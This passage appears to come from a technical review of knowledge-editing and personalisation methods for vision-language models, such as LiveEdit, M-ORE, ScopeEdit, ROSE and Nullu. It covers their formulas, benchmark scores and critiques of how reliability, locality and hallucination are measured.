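| M-ORE | 94.6 / 93.3 | 87.4 / 87.2 | 91.3 / 90.5 | 57.3 / 51.5 | 60.8 / 60.6 |
| ScopeEdit | 100.0 / 94.5 | 93.4 / 87.3 | 99.1 / 91.4 | 53.1 / 51.2 | 60.4 / 60.7 |

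SERAC's results isolate the retrieval problem. SERAC still finds the right entry when the user repeats the edited question, but a reworded question can be closer to some other edit. On BLIP-2, its text generality fell from 89.2% to 35.4%. Its image generality equals its reliability, as expected, because its classifier never receives the picture.

M-ORE and ScopeEdit have unusually high portability scores for editors that change weights, about 20 points above the 40.4% that Huang and colleagues measured for the unedited LLaVA. Both editors change the connector as well as the language backbone, and fine-tuning the connector alone also raised portability in the same tests by Huang and colleagues. However, both editors still changed about half of the answers about look-alike pictures.

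### LiveEdit: a separate expert for every edit

LiveEdit leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each edit as a low-rank expert made of two thin matrices, $U_j$ and $V_j$. These experts work in a similar way to T-Patcher's extra neurons, but a trained network generates them, so LiveEdit doesn't run gradient descent for each edit. The network takes the hidden states for the picture, question and new answer at one layer of the backbone and produces both matrices in a single pass.

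When a user asks a question, LiveEdit first discards experts whose pictures don't match, a step the paper calls hard routing. It uses the words of the question to extract the relevant features of the picture, $\phi$, and compares them with the features $\phi_j$ stored for each edit. It keeps an expert only if

$$\phi \cdot \phi_j > \phi \cdot \phi_\Theta$$

where $\phi_\Theta$ comes from a set of artificial visual tokens learned in training. The threshold therefore adapts to each question, and no one has to set it by hand.

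Several edits may concern similar pictures but ask different things about them. Soft routing weights the remaining experts by the similarity $s_j$ between the user's question and the edit's question, then adds their outputs to the hidden state $h$:

$$\hat h = h + \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(hU_j^\top)\,V_j, \qquad w_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_j)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Suppose two experts pass the visual filter, with similarities of 3 and −2. The relevant expert gets a weight of 0.95 and the irrelevant one gets 0.001. If only the irrelevant expert passes, the fraction on the right equals 1, and the sigmoid reduces the expert's weight to 0.12. Chen and colleagues tested how much this weighting matters on BLIP-2 with 1,000 E-VQA edits. When they averaged the selected experts equally, image locality fell from 97.4% to 75.7% and image generality from 84.7% to 70.9%.

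The expert generator is trained on batches of edits with all the experts in each batch mixed together, so it learns to produce experts that still work when combined. A separate loss trains the routing features so that an edit lies close to its rewordings and alternative images, while unrelated inputs lie closer to the artificial tokens.

On LLaVA, LiveEdit's reliability fell by only 1.4 points on E-VQA and 4.2 on VLKEB between 1 and 1,000 edits. On VLKEB, generality fell more than reliability. Text generality was 95.2% after one edit, 94.5% after ten and 84.0% after 1,000, while image generality was 93.7%, 91.3% and 82.8%. Li and colleagues ran LiveEdit on LLaVA themselves and got 90.2% reliability and 81.5% image generality on E-VQA after 100 edits, slightly below what Chen and colleagues report after 1,000.

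LiveEdit's text locality was 100% at every sequence length. Its visual filter has nothing to compare when a question has no picture. That would explain the perfect score, but it would also prevent edits from ever affecting answers to text-only questions. However, LiveEdit failed all the no-image tests in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, so the two implementations may handle a missing picture differently.

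The cost of this design is that the list of experts grows with every edit, along with the work of searching it.

### M-ORE: smaller steps where earlier edits have been

M-ORE, from Li and colleagues, changes the weights directly but keeps no list of edits. In LLaVA, it edits the last seven layers of the backbone and the connector. Each weight change has the form $\Delta W = BA$, where $A$ is a random matrix with orthonormal rows that stays fixed for the whole series. It reduces a key with thousands of numbers to 512. Only $B$ changes, in one step per edit:

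$$\Delta B_t = -\eta\,G_t P_{t-1}, \qquad P_{t-1} = \Big(I + \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \bar z_s \bar z_s^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient for the new edit, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar z_s$ is the average key from edit $s$ after multiplication by $A$. The matrix $P$ shrinks the step in directions earlier edits have used. If the average keys of past edits all lie along one direction and their squared lengths sum to $q$, $P$ multiplies the gradient in that direction by $1/(1 + \lambda + q)$. Li and colleagues set $\lambda = 2000$ for LLaVA, so the step in that direction falls to half its starting size once $q$ reaches 2,001.

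This protects old edits less strictly than forbidding changes to old keys, since a new edit can still overwrite an old one if its gradient is large enough. But M-ORE can update $P$ after each edit with a short formula, without inverting a matrix or storing past examples. M-ORE takes about 0.9 seconds per edit to LLaVA, regardless of how many edits came before, compared with 88 seconds for AlphaEdit.

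M-ORE is called "modality-decoupled" because it keeps separate statistics for the connector and the text layers, averaging only over the relevant tokens. Visual features tend to have larger values than text features. In Qwen3-VL, the average output of the visual projection was 51.5, against 10 to 26 for the feed-forward layers that Li and colleagues sampled. If an editor pooled both kinds of features, images would largely determine which directions it protects.

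This explanation is plausible, but their ablations test two other parts of the method instead. When $A$ was free to change during the series, image locality on MMEdit's captions fell from 89.7% to 44.4% after 100 edits. Replacing the average key with the full set of keys slightly improved the results, so averaging only saves work.

Unrelated picture questions whose answers changed had pictures more similar to the edited ones (average cosine similarity 0.32) than questions whose answers stayed the same (0.06). The model's confidence in its original answers to them had also been lower.

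### ScopeEdit: one part for the edit, one for spreading it

ScopeEdit comes from some of the same researchers as M-ORE. It splits the fixed matrix into two parts with no directions in common and gives each its own $B$ and $P$:

$$\Delta W_t = \Delta B_{\text{local}}A_{\text{local}} + \gamma_t\,\Delta B_{\text{shared}}A_{\text{shared}}$$

The local part always learns the edit, and its statistics come from the words of the question. The shared part is meant to carry the edit over to other pictures and wordings, so its statistics use the picture and question together. A gate $\gamma_t$ controls how strongly each edit enters it:

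$$\gamma_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta(\cos(z_{\text{text}}, z_{\text{image}}) - \tau)\big)\cdot\frac{\min(\|z_{\text{text}}\|, \|z_{\text{image}}\|)}{\max(\|z_{\text{text}}\|, \|z_{\text{image}}\|)}$$

The gate $\gamma_t$ is large when the keys from the question and the picture point in similar directions and have similar lengths. If the cosine between the keys is exactly $\tau$ and one key is twice as long as the other, $\gamma_t$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

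Unlike SERAC's classifier, this gate operates only while ScopeEdit makes the edit. Once the change is in the weights, it affects every later question with a matching key, whether or not that question is in scope.

In ablations on LLaVA with 100 caption edits, removing the gate raised image generality from 86.5% to 89.8% but lowered text locality from 98.2% to 95.0% and image locality from 91.6% to 89.8%. Merging the two parts into a single update path, much like M-ORE's, lowered image generality to 78.4%.

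### Comparing scores after 100 edits

The longest series that either paper scores is 100 edits. Each paper averages reliability, both kinds of generality and both kinds of locality on MMEdit's tasks, in percent:

| Model and task | LiveEdit | M-ORE, own paper | M-ORE, ScopeEdit paper | ScopeEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, questions | 92.0 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 |
| BLIP-2, captions | 80.6 | 82.5 | 87.3 | 93.0 |
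| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 91.3 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 83.7 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 93.4 |

ScopeEdit has the best average throughout the ScopeEdit paper, but on LLaVA's questions it is below the figure Li and colleagues reported for M-ORE two months earlier. The LiveEdit scores are identical in the two papers, so only M-ORE seems to have been run again. The difference between M-ORE's scores in the two papers matters most for newer models. After 100 caption edits on Qwen2-VL, the ScopeEdit paper reports image generality of 78.0% for ScopeEdit and 73.0% for M-ORE. On Qwen3-VL, the scores are 73.8% and 65.4%. M-ORE scored about 80% on both models in its own paper.

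These averages may also be a poor measure of whether old edits survive. Li and colleagues define reliability by testing each edit immediately after making it, so an editor could erase every old edit and still score 100%. They define locality by comparing the model with its state one edit earlier, so small changes could accumulate without lowering the score. If each edit changed 1% of unrelated answers and none changed back, average locality would be 99%, but only 37% of the original answers would remain after 100 edits.

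MEND's text locality scores depend heavily on how locality is defined. After ten edits to LLaVA on E-VQA, Li and colleagues report text locality of 78.7%, whereas Chen and colleagues, who compare answers with those of the original model, report 2.1%. In Li and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2, MEND's text locality rises from 69.4% after ten edits to 90.4% after 100, when its reliability is 1%. This may be because a model that is already ruined changes little from one edit to the next.

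The printed definition of reliability doesn't fit every reported score. MEND scored 100% on BLIP-2's questions after one edit and 2.3% after ten. If the same first edit succeeded in the longer series and each edit was tested immediately, the average over the ten tests would be at least 10%. Some of the scores may therefore come from retesting earlier edits at the end of the series.

The one-edit scores are no use as a baseline either. Many of the caption scores look like token accuracy on a single caption, because they are multiples of 1/13 for BLIP-2 (such as 30.77%) and 1/17 for LLaVA (such as 94.12%).

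Tests that don't depend on these definitions provide better evidence for M-ORE. After 100 edits, the edited model's accuracy on parts of the MME benchmark stayed close to the unedited model's, and hidden states for unrelated inputs had hardly changed after 500. M-ORE's results on VLKEB's sequential test were also steady, while fine-tuning lost about 30 points of reliability.

### ROSE: forbidding changes to old keys

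ROSE, from Song and colleagues, edits a side copy of one feed-forward matrix, as WISE does, and keeps the original. For each edit, it stores two directions: the average of the visual tokens' inputs to that matrix, and the input at the last token of the question. It removes whatever earlier edits already cover and collects the rest in a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns. Before each training step, it corrects the gradient $g$:

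$$g \leftarrow (g - g\,QQ^\top) \odot M$$

The subtraction has the same purpose as the protected edit in the two-dimensional example. It removes any change that would affect the stored directions, however large the gradient. The mask $M$ is meant to protect the model's general abilities. It is 1 for the weights that have moved furthest from their original values and 0 for all others, so ROSE concentrates its changes in a small set of weights.

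The two safeguards partly work against each other. A row such as $(1, -1)$ has no effect on the direction $(1, 1)$, but if the mask sets its second entry to zero, the resulting row, $(1, 0)$, does affect it. Since ROSE applies the mask last, its protection of old edits is only approximate. This protection also covers only two directions per edit, although LLaVA's visual tokens alone supply 576 inputs. Before the first edit, no weight has changed, so the rule as printed would block all changes, and the implementation must start in some other way.

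At inference, ROSE compares the user's picture and question with those of every stored edit and takes the highest picture similarity, $s_v$, and the highest question similarity, $s_p$. It uses the side copy if two conditions hold: both scores exceed a low minimum, and either one exceeds a higher threshold or the two are nearly equal. It then mixes in only the parts of the side copy's output that differ most from the original's.

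Because ROSE finds the two maxima separately, they can come from different edits. Suppose one edit concerns a photo of Messi on a pitch, and another pairs the question "Who is the person in the picture?" with a photo of an actor. The same question about a photo of an unedited footballer could match the first edit's picture and the second edit's wording. Such accidental matches become more likely as the number of edits grows. They are harmless if the side copy gives the same answer as the original, but the gate does not ensure that it will.

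Song and colleagues tested ROSE on sequences of up to 1,000 edits and describe it as stable throughout and competitive with the best existing editors.

### Two edits behind one answer

All these tests score each edit separately, but some questions depend on two edits. For example, a binding edit might make a model identify the cover of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* as *Neuromancer*, and a later text edit might make it name Harper Lee as the author of *Neuromancer*. If a user then shows the model the cover and asks who wrote the book, it should answer Harper Lee.

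*MemEIC* (2025) tests editors on questions that need one visual and one textual edit together. It introduces an editor with separate memories and adapters for each kind of edit. SERAC would struggle with such questions because it retrieves only one edit at a time. ROSE's gate requires both a visual and a textual match, so it isn't designed to store an edit made in text alone. M-ORE and ScopeEdit put every edit into the same weights, where the model could in principle combine them, but neither was tested on questions of this kind.

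Some updates are also far larger than any series of edits described here. MMKU-Bench contains about 13,000 changed facts. The model learned very little of this with WISE, and full fine-tuning damaged its general abilities, so neither method is a satisfactory substitute for retraining at that scale.

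## Editing visual concepts, relations and personal knowledge

Most of the edits described so far concern one entity, such as Messi or *The French Lieutenant's Woman*. If an edit makes a model recognise Messi, every test picture shows the same man. But a visual concept covers many things of the same kind, such as all nadaswarams, which are wooden wind instruments from South India. An edit that teaches a model to recognise a nadaswaram from one photograph should also work for one by another maker in another setting.

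Nikandrou and colleagues test this kind of edit with the CulturalBind benchmark. To compare it with benchmarks for entities, they converted pictures to vectors with the SigLIP2 model and measured how similar each picture used in an edit was to a second picture of the same thing. The average cosine similarity was 0.756 in CulturalBind, 0.853 in VLKEB and 0.845 for the entity edits in MMKE-Bench. For CulturalBind's unrelated pictures, used to test locality, it was 0.688.

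A new picture of a nadaswaram may therefore be only slightly more similar to the one used in the edit than an unrelated picture is. The similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.12 around both averages. If they are normally distributed, an editor that used only picture similarity, with a threshold halfway between the averages, would be right about 61% of the time. The wording of the question would help, but less when a user asks "What is this instrument called?" about a different instrument.

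False answers, which many benchmarks use for entities, are also awkward for concepts. If an edit makes a model call the nadaswaram an oboe, it's unclear what the model should call a real oboe. Nikandrou and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting mistakes the model actually makes.

### What models know before the edit

CulturalBind has 1,090 concepts and 3,216 pictures from 14 regions. Nearly 40% of the concepts are foods and drinks, and the rest include animals, instruments, artefacts, traditions and sports. GPT-5.2 used Wikipedia to write 5,321 questions about the concepts' appearance and 5,298 about facts that a picture can't show. For the picture version of a factual question, the researchers replaced the concept's name with a phrase such as "this wind instrument".

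The table shows scores for unedited models, in percent:

| Model | Describes the concept from its name | Factual question, named | Recognises the concept | Factual question, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 52.2 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

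Larger models are much better at answering text questions about these concepts but only somewhat better at recognising them in pictures. Accuracy on the three models tested was 0.4 to 2.1 points higher when a question both named and showed the concept than when it only named it, so the picture itself isn't a distraction.

GPT-5.2's drop of 27.5 points may be exaggerated because the researchers removed questions it could answer without the picture. This excluded its lucky guesses but may have left in some by other models.

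Nikandrou and colleagues also conclude that text knowledge and recognition are "largely decoupled", because the correlation between them is only 0.16 to 0.37 and doesn't strengthen with scale. But the correlation depends on the share $p$ of concepts a model can describe:

$$r = \frac{\bar x_{\text{known}} - \bar x_{\text{unknown}}}{s}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average recognition score in each group and $s$ is the standard deviation over all concepts. GPT-5.2 can describe 90.5% of the concepts, so the square root is 0.29, compared with 0.50 for the smallest Qwen3-VL. This difference alone would cut the correlation by about 40%. The link is clearer in the recognition scores, where the smallest Qwen3-VL scored 42.4% on concepts it could describe and 15.9% on the others.

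### What one edit adds

Nearly every editor could correct a single mistake, but the correction often failed on new examples of the same concept. After the connector was fine-tuned, the models correctly named at least 98.5% of the edited pictures but only 22.5% to 25.1% of the new ones. When the last language layer was fine-tuned instead, they correctly named 62% to 70% of the new pictures. Huang and colleagues made the same two kinds of edit to LLaVA-1.5 for entities in VLKEB, and image generality was above 95% for both. The models and scoring also differ, so the change from entities to concepts may explain only part of the gap.

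CulturalBind also has two portability tests. Text portability asks about the concept's appearance without a picture, such as the shape of a nadaswaram's bell. Image portability shows the edited picture and asks for a fact about the concept. Each cell gives the text score, then the image score, in percent:

| Editor | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, connector | 15.7 / 16.0 | 21.3 / 20.6 | 22.0 / 20.7 |
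| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 14.0 / 14.1 | 19.2 / 15.6 | 20.7 / 17.4 |
| IKE | 15.8 / 17.4 | 20.7 / 23.2 | 21.2 / 28.1 |
| MEND | 12.7 / 12.5 | 17.8 / 13.8 | 20.6 / 15.9 |
| GRACE | 15.7 / 15.0 | 21.3 / 17.0 | 22.0 / 19.4 |
| WISE-T | 7.2 / 8.0 | 17.3 / 14.2 | 12.1 / 7.6 |
| WISE-V | 12.7 / 10.5 | 19.3 / 15.2 | 13.7 / 8.2 |

The text scores in the first row are what the unedited models would get, because text questions never pass through the connector. No editor improved on that baseline by more than 0.1 points, and WISE-T cut the smallest model's score by more than half. Showing the models a nadaswaram with its name therefore didn't measurably improve their answers to text questions about its appearance.

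This test requires more than a binding edit is usually meant to achieve. The training example teaches the model to produce the right name, but it may not mention the feature in the text question.

The image questions have no such exact baseline, but GRACE's scores are probably close to what a baseline would be, because its edits rarely affect anything except the edited question. IKE scores 2 to 9 points higher than GRACE and connector fine-tuning 1 to 4 points higher, while MEND scores lower than GRACE on every model.

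Nikandrou and colleagues also compared a sample of portability answers before and after editing. Across the three models and both tests, 236 wrong answers became right, 198 right answers became wrong, and the other 2,290 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that most editors change layers too late for the model to use the new identity when it recalls facts. The connector comes before those layers, and editing it gave image portability scores 2 to 5 points higher than editing the last language layer.

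Missing knowledge is another likely cause. Zhang and colleagues screened MC-MKE to keep only facts that their models could already recall, but CulturalBind has no such screening. A model that can't give the origin of a nadaswaram from its name still won't be able to give it after learning to recognise one.

### Learning one concept after another

To test sequential editing, Nikandrou and colleagues applied up to 250 edits to the models in five random orders. They left out IKE, which doesn't accumulate edits, and MEND, whose editor network is trained on the original weights. Performance fell sharply within 50 edits. After 250 edits, fine-tuning the last language layer had reduced the average score of both Qwen3-VL models to nearly zero.

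They then compared the first and last quarters of a series on the smaller Qwen3-VL:

| Editor | Reliability, first quarter | Reliability, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, connector | 8.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 19.2 | 54.4 |
| WISE-T | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| WISE-V | 29.6 | 31.2 |

Fine-tuning mostly erased the early corrections. WISE did poorly on both groups, which suggests that its stored edits interfere with one another. These scores are hard to reconcile with a collapse at 250 edits. They are all multiples of 0.8%, which fits 125 test cases, or 25 in each of five orders. The comparison probably comes from series of 100 edits.

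### Editing with more than one photograph

CulturalBind uses one photograph for each edit, so the model has little evidence of which features define the concept. *MIKE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests edits that use up to four. The benchmark covers 1,103 specific entities, such as individual people and buildings, that the models couldn't already name. After an edit, the model has to name the entity in a new picture, include its name in a caption, or say whether it appears in a crowded scene.

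These tasks gave very different results for image generality on MiniGPT-4, in percent:

| Editor | Name | Caption | Crowded scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 69.4 | 17.4 | 49.6 |
| SERAC | 72.3 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| IKE | 93.1 | 9.0 | 26.6 |

With IKE, the model could give the name as a short answer but rarely wrote a correct caption that contained it. The crowded-scene question requires only "yes" or "no", so MEND's 49.6% may be no better than guessing. SERAC's perfect score may not show recognition either, since the method preserved only 18.5% of answers about other entities in that task.

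Extra pictures helped; with MEND on the caption task, reliability rose from 48.7% with one picture to 81.2% with several, and most of the gain came from the second picture. But image locality tended to fall as the number of pictures grew. Adding random noise to the single picture, which requires no extra pictures, raised MEND's image generality on the naming task from 67.3% to 75.5%.

All of these photographs still showed the same entity. For a concept, the natural next test would be to edit with several different nadaswarams.

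### Gestures and free-form descriptions

*MMKE-Bench* replaces the triple of subject, relation and object with a picture and a short description in ordinary language. It has 2,940 such pieces of knowledge and 8,363 pictures, and covers three kinds of edit:

| Kind | Test edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual entity | 955 | A picture of Wayne Rooney replaces one of Zlatan Ibrahimović, and the description gives a false nationality and club |
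| Visual meaning | 293 | A substitution signal replaces a football referee's offside signal, and the description moves the restart to the penalty spot |
| Personal knowledge | 511 | The description explains a user's connection with a toy puppet |

Edits to visual concepts and relations change something the model may have already learned. Personal knowledge is new to the model, so the researchers did not need to make it false.

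Reliability has a text version, which names the subject, and an image version, which shows it. Each cell gives LLaVA-1.5's text reliability, image reliability and portability after one edit, in percent:

| Editor | Entities | Meanings | Personal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 53.9 / 49.5 / 41.2 | 49.2 / 48.3 / 14.5 | 58.2 / 47.8 / 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 35.7 / 38.7 / 37.6 | 28.9 / 51.4 / 27.8 | 42.4 / 40.2 / 23.4 |
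| Knowledge Editor | 46.5 / 46.2 / 48.8 | 47.8 / 38.8 / 24.1 | 54.9 / 48.7 / 23.7 |
| MEND | 51.3 / 47.2 / 41.8 | 41.2 / 46.6 / 23.3 | 50.9 / 45.1 / 14.5 |
| SERAC | 35.7 / 35.0 / 40.2 | 29.0 / 30.0 / 20.7 | 42.2 / 36.3 / 13.6 |
| IKE | 63.5 / 60.0 / 51.3 | 63.5 / 61.9 / 26.1 | 75.7 / 62.7 / 22.9 |

The connector row again gives the unedited model's text scores, so LLaVA scored 42.4% on questions about a user's private life before learning anything about the user. The benchmark uses token accuracy, so the model must get credit for words that anyone could guess.

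SERAC's text scores are almost identical to this baseline. It also preserved at least 99% of answers about unrelated pictures. The researchers suggest that good retrieval may explain this, but a simpler explanation is that SERAC almost never applied its edits.

The researchers conclude that meanings and personal knowledge are harder to edit than entities. On BLIP-2, this is true of personal knowledge, where fine-tuning the last language layer raised text reliability by only 5 points over the baseline, compared with 18 for entities. But on LLaVA, the same method raised it by 18 points for entities, 20 for meanings and 16 for personal knowledge, and IKE's gain was smallest for entities.

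The drop in portability doesn't come from a fair comparison, because the tests differ. For entities, the model answers a text-only question, such as when the builder of the Eiffel Tower was born. For the other two kinds, it receives two pictures joined together and must find the right subject before answering, for example to give the colour of the top worn by the referee who is signalling offside.

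Like a nadaswaram, a referee's gesture is a concept, since any referee can make it. Most editors did almost as well on a second picture of the gesture as on the first, but connector fine-tuning fell from 51.4% to 40.7%. This fits its poor results on new instances in CulturalBind.

### Relations between objects in one picture

Some tests do edit relations between objects. Ma and colleagues took questions for *ComprehendEdit* from a dataset that covers 66 spatial relationships, such as whether one object is behind another. The visual meanings in *MMKE-Bench* include interactions between people and objects, but its main results group these with gestures, textures and art styles. Zeng and colleagues also test edits on pictures that contain several interacting entities.

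Suppose a model says that a cat is to the left of a dog, and we correct this to "right". The model should now also say that the dog is to the left of the cat, while its answers about other cats and dogs should stay the same. If the picture is mirrored, it should answer "left". None of these benchmarks is built around such reversals, so a model that has only learned to answer "right" could still get a high reliability score.

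### Teaching a model a user's own things

Researchers usually say "personalisation" when they mean teaching a model about someone's pet, mug or friend. It resembles a binding edit, but there is normally no old name to replace, and the user can supply several photographs. Personalisation and knowledge editing overlap in *MMKE-Bench*, which takes its pictures of pets and personal items from the data for two early personalisation methods, MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, both from 2024.

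*Gate-and-Merge* (Ding and Yao, 2026) describes how methods for personalizing vision-language models work. MyVLM adds a separate detector for each concept and passes a learned vector to the language model when the detector finds a match. Yo'LLaVA adds a new word to the model's vocabulary, along with a learned prompt that describes the concept. A later method, RAP-MLLM, stores pictures and descriptions in a database and retrieves them when needed.

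Their own method, Gate-and-Merge, gives each concept a new word and a low-rank adapter in the language backbone. Training uses ten pictures of the concept and about 100 of similar-looking things, together with captions and conversations. When a user asks a question, the adapter for concept $c$ becomes active if

$$\text{the question contains the name of } c \quad\text{or}\quad s_c \ge 0.3$$

where $s_c$ is the average similarity between a stored vector for the concept and the best-matching parts of the picture. The "or" matters for transfer, because a text-only question that uses the name can still activate the adapter. A gate that always required a matching picture would block it.

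When a picture contains several known concepts, the method combines their adapters. It randomly drops 80% of each adapter's values and multiplies the rest by five to keep the expected total the same. Where the remaining values disagree in sign, it keeps only those that match the sign of their sum. For example, if three adapters would change one weight by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the method discards −0.2 and averages the other two. Dropping 80% of values instead of 30% raised accuracy at recognising several concepts together from 31.5% to 69.9%.

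Ding and Yao tested directly whether the learned facts are available in text, with questions such as "What is the hair color of" followed by the concept's name. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Method | One concept, text only | One concept, with a picture | Several concepts, text only | Several concepts, with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-and-Merge | 76.4 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| Yo'LLaVA | 71.5 | 64.7 | 57.3 | 52.4 |
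| RAP-MLLM | 53.3 | 72.5 | 42.6 | 58.8 |

Both methods that train the model on the concept did better in text than with a picture, the reverse of the usual pattern after a binding edit. This is largely because their training includes conversations about the concept as well as its name. RAP-MLLM did worse in text, but the researchers had removed its stored picture for that test, and the stored description may not have mentioned details such as hair colour.

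The exact figures are uncertain. On text questions about one concept, the paper's text gives 66.4% for Gate-and-Merge, 61.5% for Yo'LLaVA and 50.3% for RAP-MLLM, though the order of the methods is the same. There is also no score for a model that hasn't learned the concepts, so we can't tell how many answers were guesses.

Personalisation studies also differ from editing studies in what they check. Ding and Yao test whether the model wrongly finds a concept in similar-looking pictures, but not whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Gate-and-Merge leaves the original weights unchanged, so those answers should change only when an adapter activates by mistake.

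Many newer methods avoid training for each new concept. *Online-PVLM* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates a vector for a new concept when the user introduces it, and tests the method on a benchmark of 1,292 concepts. *Ego* (2026) also works without training and includes tests on video. *ReCoG* (2026) stores notes on how each pair of similar concepts differs, because a description that fits the user's mug may also fit a friend's.

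Methods like these keep the fact outside the model's weights, so the system can use it for a text question only by finding the right entry from the name. Their tests often don't show whether the system can do this. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the model recognise what a picture shows and add the user's details to a caption. *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models With In-context Prompt Tuning* (2026) builds three types of question, all of which come with a picture.

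## Editing weights to reduce invented objects

A vision-language model describing a photograph of a bedroom may mention a chair that isn't there, probably because beds and chairs often appear together in its training data. A fact edit can do little about this error, called object hallucination, because a model trained to leave the chair out of one description may invent a lamp in the next.

The editors Nullu, HIME and MPD find directions in the language backbone's hidden states that are associated with invented objects, then change the weights so that those directions no longer affect some layers. The change applies to every input. Reliability and generality cannot be measured because there is no edited question or new answer, so researchers count invented objects before and after the edit. These models already rely too little on the image before any edit, a problem that fact edits can cause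 as a side effect.

### How Nullu removes a direction

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from LURE, a dataset with an accurate and an inaccurate description of each picture. GPT-3.5 wrote the inaccurate description by replacing objects in the accurate one with objects a model would be likely to invent, such as those that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

They run the model on the picture with each description in turn. At each layer, they average the hidden states over all the tokens, which gives one vector per description. Subtracting the truthful vector from the other cancels much of what the two descriptions share. The differences for all the pairs form the rows of a matrix $E$, which the researchers break down by singular value decomposition:

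$$E = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The first column of $V$ is the direction in which the differences are largest overall. The second is the largest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Nullu keeps the first $k$ columns, $V_k$, and removes them from the input to the feed-forward weights. Yang and colleagues write hidden states as rows, which puts the projection on the left of the weight matrix. With hidden states as columns, as in $W_1 h$, it goes on the right:

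$$\tilde W = W\,(I - V_k V_k^\top) = W - (W V_k)\,V_k^\top$$

The second form shows that the change has rank at most $k$. With $k = 1$, it is a rank-one change like ROME's, except that it sets the output for the chosen direction to zero instead of to a new value.

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and the differences for two pairs are $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(1.2,\ 1.6)$. Both lie along $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, so this is the direction to remove. With made-up weights, the edit gives

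$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\0.16&-0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(2, 1)$ has a component of 2 along $v$. Removing that component leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, which changes the output from $(2, 3)$ to $(0.8,\ 0.2)$. An input along $v$ now produces zero, while the output for an input perpendicular to $v$ is unchanged. If we put the projection on the left instead, $v$ would still produce an output of about $(-0.29,\ 0.22)$.

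After the edit, attention and any unedited layers can still use whatever the hidden state contains along $v$, because a feed-forward layer adds its output to that state rather than replacing it.

Nullu edits the second half of the backbone's layers. It removes four directions from LLaVA-1.5, eight from MiniGPT-4, and 16 or 32 from mPLUG-Owl2, depending on the test.

### Counting invented objects

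The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of those in the picture:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentions of invented objects}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}$$

If a caption mentions a bed, a lamp and a chair, but the image has no chair, the caption counts as a failure for $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ and adds one invented object out of three mentions to $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$. Neither score penalises a caption for leaving out objects that are in the image.

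POPE consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half are about an absent object, which may be chosen at random, common in the dataset, or often seen with the objects in the picture. Questions of the last kind, called adversarial, are the hardest.

Yang and colleagues tested captions of up to 64 tokens for 500 COCO photographs. The table shows $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ in percent, where lower is better. DoLa, OPERA, VCD and HALC change how the model chooses each token, while Woodpecker and LURE correct the finished caption.

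| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, greedy decoding | 20.4 | 32.4 | 22.9 |
| No edit, beam search | 19.5 | 30.1 | 20.3 |
| DoLa | 20.2 | 31.9 | 22.4 |
| OPERA | 17.5 | 29.7 | 20.1 |
| VCD | 20.3 | 29.0 | 22.8 |
| Woodpecker | 23.9 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| LURE | 19.5 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| HALC | 16.9 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| Nullu | 15.2 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

Nullu did best on all three models. It uses beam search, which keeps several candidate captions at each step, with LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, so beam search is the fair baseline for those two models. Against that baseline, Nullu's improvement on LLaVA is 4.3 points instead of 5.2.

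The result also depends on the number of directions. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ on LLaVA was 20.2% with two directions, 15.2% with four and 17.8% with eight. The main result uses the best of these settings, so the researchers may have tuned Nullu on the same test they report results for.

On POPE, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points for LLaVA, 1.3 to 1.7 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 11.5 to 13.5 for MiniGPT-4. Before the edit, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to 97% of questions about objects that were present and 68% (calculated from its accuracy) of those about randomly chosen absent objects. After the edit, those rates fell to 79% and 24%, so the model made far fewer false claims but missed more objects that were there.

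### Adjusting the edit layer by layer

Akl, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *HIME*, argue that removing the same directions completely from every edited layer can also erase real objects from a model's descriptions. In their example, LLaVA describes a photograph of a bed and invents a chair and a couch. After Nullu's edit, the description no longer mentions the chair, but it also omits the bed.

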